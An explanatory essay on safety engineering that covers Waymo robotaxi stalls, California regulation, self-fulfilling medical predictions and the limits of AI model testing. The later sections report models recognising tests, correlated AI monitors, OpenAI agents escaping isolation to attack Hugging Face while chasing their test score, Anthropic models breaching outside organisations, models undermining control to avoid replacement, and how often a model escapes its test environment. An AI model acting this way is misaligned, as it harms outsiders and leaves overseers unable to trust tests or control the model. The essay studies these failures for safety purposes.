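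Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests. It can also tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars then need not ask the assistants about dark lights. This should prevent the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check. If staff forgot to cancel the message after the power returned, a car might mistake a hidden traffic light for a dark one and drive out in front of traffic that has a green light. Waymo may have a safeguard against this. The human check was not perfect either, since the remote assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer about a school bus.

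### Who checks the fleet?

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules, which it summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. If the cars drive 50,000 miles without a serious incident, the 3/*p* rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that such incidents happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. Ten cars could cover that distance in under two weeks of continuous driving, and they would be too few to overload the remote assistants.

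Other parts of the rules do concern the fleet. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When local officials declare an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet.

Companies must describe a safety case covering their hardware, software and operations. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so each company must say which standards and methods it used. It must also explain how its evidence supports the case, but need not submit all the evidence, which may be too long and technical. This saves work, but a reviewer who sees only the explanation is less likely to find a mistake like those in the Nimrod safety case.

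Responsibility is also divided between agencies. When Waymo wanted to extend its service to more of California, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as in San Francisco. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected this objection because the DMV is responsible for road safety. However, the DMV had approved the extension on 21 November 2025, a month before the power cut. The Commission's staff asked Waymo how it would protect passengers and the public during a major disruption, and approved the extension in August 2026 after it answered.

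A control diagram would show this gap. One regulator approves the plan for passengers, the other approves the cars, and city officials see the traffic jam. Smith says local officials are often among the people who know the most in this field and have the least power. The new emergency zones give them some power, but only once an emergency has begun. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans in advance, consult the city about them and update them as their fleets grow.

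### Medical predictions that make themselves true

Developers usually test a medical prediction model on the records of past patients. A common measure is the AUC, or area under the curve, which appears in the title of *Unsafe at any AUC*. For a model that predicts death, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Developers also check *calibration*. In a well-calibrated model, about 60 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 60 per cent die.

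Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients and still have a good AUC after doctors start using it. One of their examples is radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer. The following numbers are made up.

A hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and treats them all with radiotherapy. Within a year, 20 of the first group and 60 of the second die. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 20 per cent risk of death for slow tumours and 60 per cent for fast ones. Doctors then stop giving radiotherapy to patients with fast tumours, to spare them the side effects, because they will probably die anyway. But radiotherapy works particularly well on fast tumours, and without it 90 of these patients die.

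| Treatment | Deaths, slow tumours | Deaths, fast tumours | All deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for everyone, as in the records | 20 | 60 | 80 | 0.71 |
| No radiotherapy for fast tumours | 20 | 90 | 110 | 0.85 |
| Radiotherapy for everyone, extra treatment for fast tumours | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.57 |

Thirty more patients die, and the AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.85 because the groups are now easier to tell apart. In the last row, doctors use the same prediction to give patients with fast tumours extra treatment that saves half of those who would have died. The AUC falls to 0.57, so a hospital that judged the model by its AUC would keep the harmful use and abandon the helpful one.

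A calibration check would show a change, because the model predicted 60 deaths among patients with fast tumours and 90 died. But calibration would also be poor if only 30 had died, so poor calibration does not distinguish harm from benefit. If the model stays perfectly calibrated in both groups, the death rates have not changed, and van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions.

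Developers often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on recent patients. In the harmful case, the new version would predict a 90 per cent risk of death for fast tumours. The prediction would be correct as long as nobody treated them, and doctors would have even less reason to try. Verification cannot detect this reinforcing feedback loop, because the model meets its specification throughout. The failed assumption is that people will act the same once the tool is in use.

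The argument shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. Withholding treatment is sometimes right, for example when the treatment would cause suffering without prolonging life. The doctors mistook a prediction of who would die for a prediction of who would benefit from treatment. To avoid this mistake, analysts should ask which decision a prediction is supposed to change, then estimate what would happen to the patient under each option. The most reliable way to check is a randomised trial that measures deaths or other outcomes that matter to patients.

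A specification can also set the wrong target. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's treatment as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias, but not about the bias introduced by using cost to measure illness.

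Hospitals need trials like the one in Taiwan that Lin, Liu and colleagues reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024). It involved 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. An AI read the patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and identified patients at high risk of dying. Only one of the two groups of doctors received its warnings. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3 per cent in the other, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be very small.

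Most of the benefit went to patients whom the AI classified as high-risk, and these patients received more intensive care when their doctors had the warnings. The trial therefore measured the AI, the warning and the doctors' response together. It does not show whether the same software would save lives in a hospital with no spare intensive care beds, or what the warnings would do after several years, when doctors might rely on them more and lose some of their own skill.

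### What tests of AI models can show

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. They set thresholds that require stronger safeguards or a delay if a model crosses them. Some also write safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments a developer could use, including that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, and that it would not try.

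The first of these arguments is getting harder to make. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that people could misuse their models for biological weapons. Developers then have to rely more on safeguards or on the model's behaviour.

A model could behave worse than anything testers find. In 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that a version of GPT-4o flattered its users so much that it encouraged some of them in unhealthy behaviour. Some models also recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found this so often in Claude 4.6 that it did not consider its results reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developers'.

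Test results are weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested. By the 3/*p* rule, 3,000 passed tests would rule out misbehaviour in more than one case in 1,000. But suppose the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then only the other 300 tests count, and they rule out only a rate above one in 100. If the developers don't know how many tests the model recognises, they cannot say what rate of misbehaviour the 3,000 results rule out.

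Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, but two monitors that learned from similar data may miss the same harmful actions, much as two pumps may fail together if their bearings came from the same bad batch. If each monitor misses one action in 100 and the beta factor (the share of failures with a common cause) is 10 per cent, both will miss about one action in 900, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if their misses were independent.

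### When a safety test harms outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents should have stayed within the test, but they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and METR published separate accounts in August, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test would score them.

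Anthropic disclosed in the same month that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured. In both cases, the developers were trying to measure a danger and exposed outsiders to it without their consent.

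Ordinary verification might have prevented some of this harm, because engineers can check that a network's settings match the test's specification before they start. The attack on Hugging Face also resembles the Waymo queue, because testing one agent at a time would not show what 1,200 would do together. Suppose a developer had found that a single agent had a one in 10,000 chance of attacking an outsider. If the agents acted independently, the chance that two or more of the 1,200 would attack would be about 0.7 per cent. That calculation is unreliable once the agents can exchange messages, because one agent's actions can then influence another's.

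A systems analyst would treat the test as a dangerous operation. The losses to prevent would include harm to people outside the company, and the controls would include someone who watches the agents and can stop them. That person needs prompt feedback. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

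After these incidents, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This prevents further harm from the tests, but the company also learns less about what its models can do. In STPA terms, stopping a test is a control action that may be unsafe if the company releases the model anyway, and competition makes such a release more likely.

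### Is the hazard in the model or in the system around it?

Researchers disagree about how far work on AI models alone can make AI safe. Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised an international report by 96 experts for treating safety mainly as preventing harmful outputs. Like Leveson, he thinks this confuses safety with reliability. A very accurate facial recognition system can help a government persecute people. Pilots can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts if they have current measurements and training.

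Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because he thinks engineers can set safety requirements only for a particular use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. He recommends simpler, more specialised models for many safety-critical jobs. This is good advice for a hospital that needs one prediction, but it is less useful to a regulator deciding what to do about general-purpose models that millions of people already use.

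Kroll and colleagues think most AI safety research tries to improve the model or add technical parts to it, and neglects incentives, management and the people who use the model. They recommend senior safety staff and rewards for employees who persistently look for faults. They also reject asking what risks come "from AI" itself, especially from hypothetical future inventions, because they think this distracts from how real systems cause harm.

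The evidence from vehicles and hospitals supports them. The San Francisco queue came from the size of the fleet and the number of assistants. The cancer model did harm because of how doctors used it, and improving its AUC would not have saved those patients. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the risk from a dangerous model depends largely on how its developer responds, and report that audits of whole systems and organisations are "not common" in AI. Yet most of their research agenda concerns technical methods, because they left policy research out of its scope.

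The laboratory incidents are harder to explain without looking at the model. Unlike a relief valve, an AI agent may look for a way out of its test environment or behave better when it is being observed. Bengio and colleagues report that some models have used their limited abilities to undermine human control in certain experiments, for example to avoid being replaced, though current abilities are not enough for people to lose control altogether. Developers need to measure these properties of a model, even if the measurements alone cannot establish safety.

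How well the surrounding safeguards work can also depend on the model. Suppose a model tries to leave its test environment in one run in 1,000, and one attempt in 50 succeeds, so it gets out once in 50,000 runs. Engineers could halve this rate by making the model try half as often or by making the environment twice as hard to leave. Now suppose the next model tries equally often but is better at finding weaknesses, and half of its attempts succeed. It gets out once in 2,000 runs, which is 25 times as often, even though the environment is the same. A safety case for the old model would therefore provide little evidence that the new one is safe.

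The systems researchers have methods that deal with exactly this kind of interaction, but they can't analyse the system properly if they treat the model as a fixed part. Barrett and colleagues included an AI with unintended goals in their STPA diagram, but they needed other research to estimate how likely such goals were.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) take a position between the two approaches. They consider research on models essential but think the most important dangers have moved to the systems around the models, where errors can look like normal work and weaken people's ability to correct them. Their perspective article does not measure how common these errors are.

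One of their recommendations is that an AI agent should only suggest actions, while a separate system decides which to allow. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. This would be useful whichever side is right, because it protects people from a model that makes mistakes as well as from one with unintended aims. But engineers would have to test the separate system against the model it controls, and repeat the tests whenever they replaced that model with a more capable one. They would also have to work out how many requests a fleet of agents could send to the people who approve them, or those people might fall behind as Waymo's assistants did.
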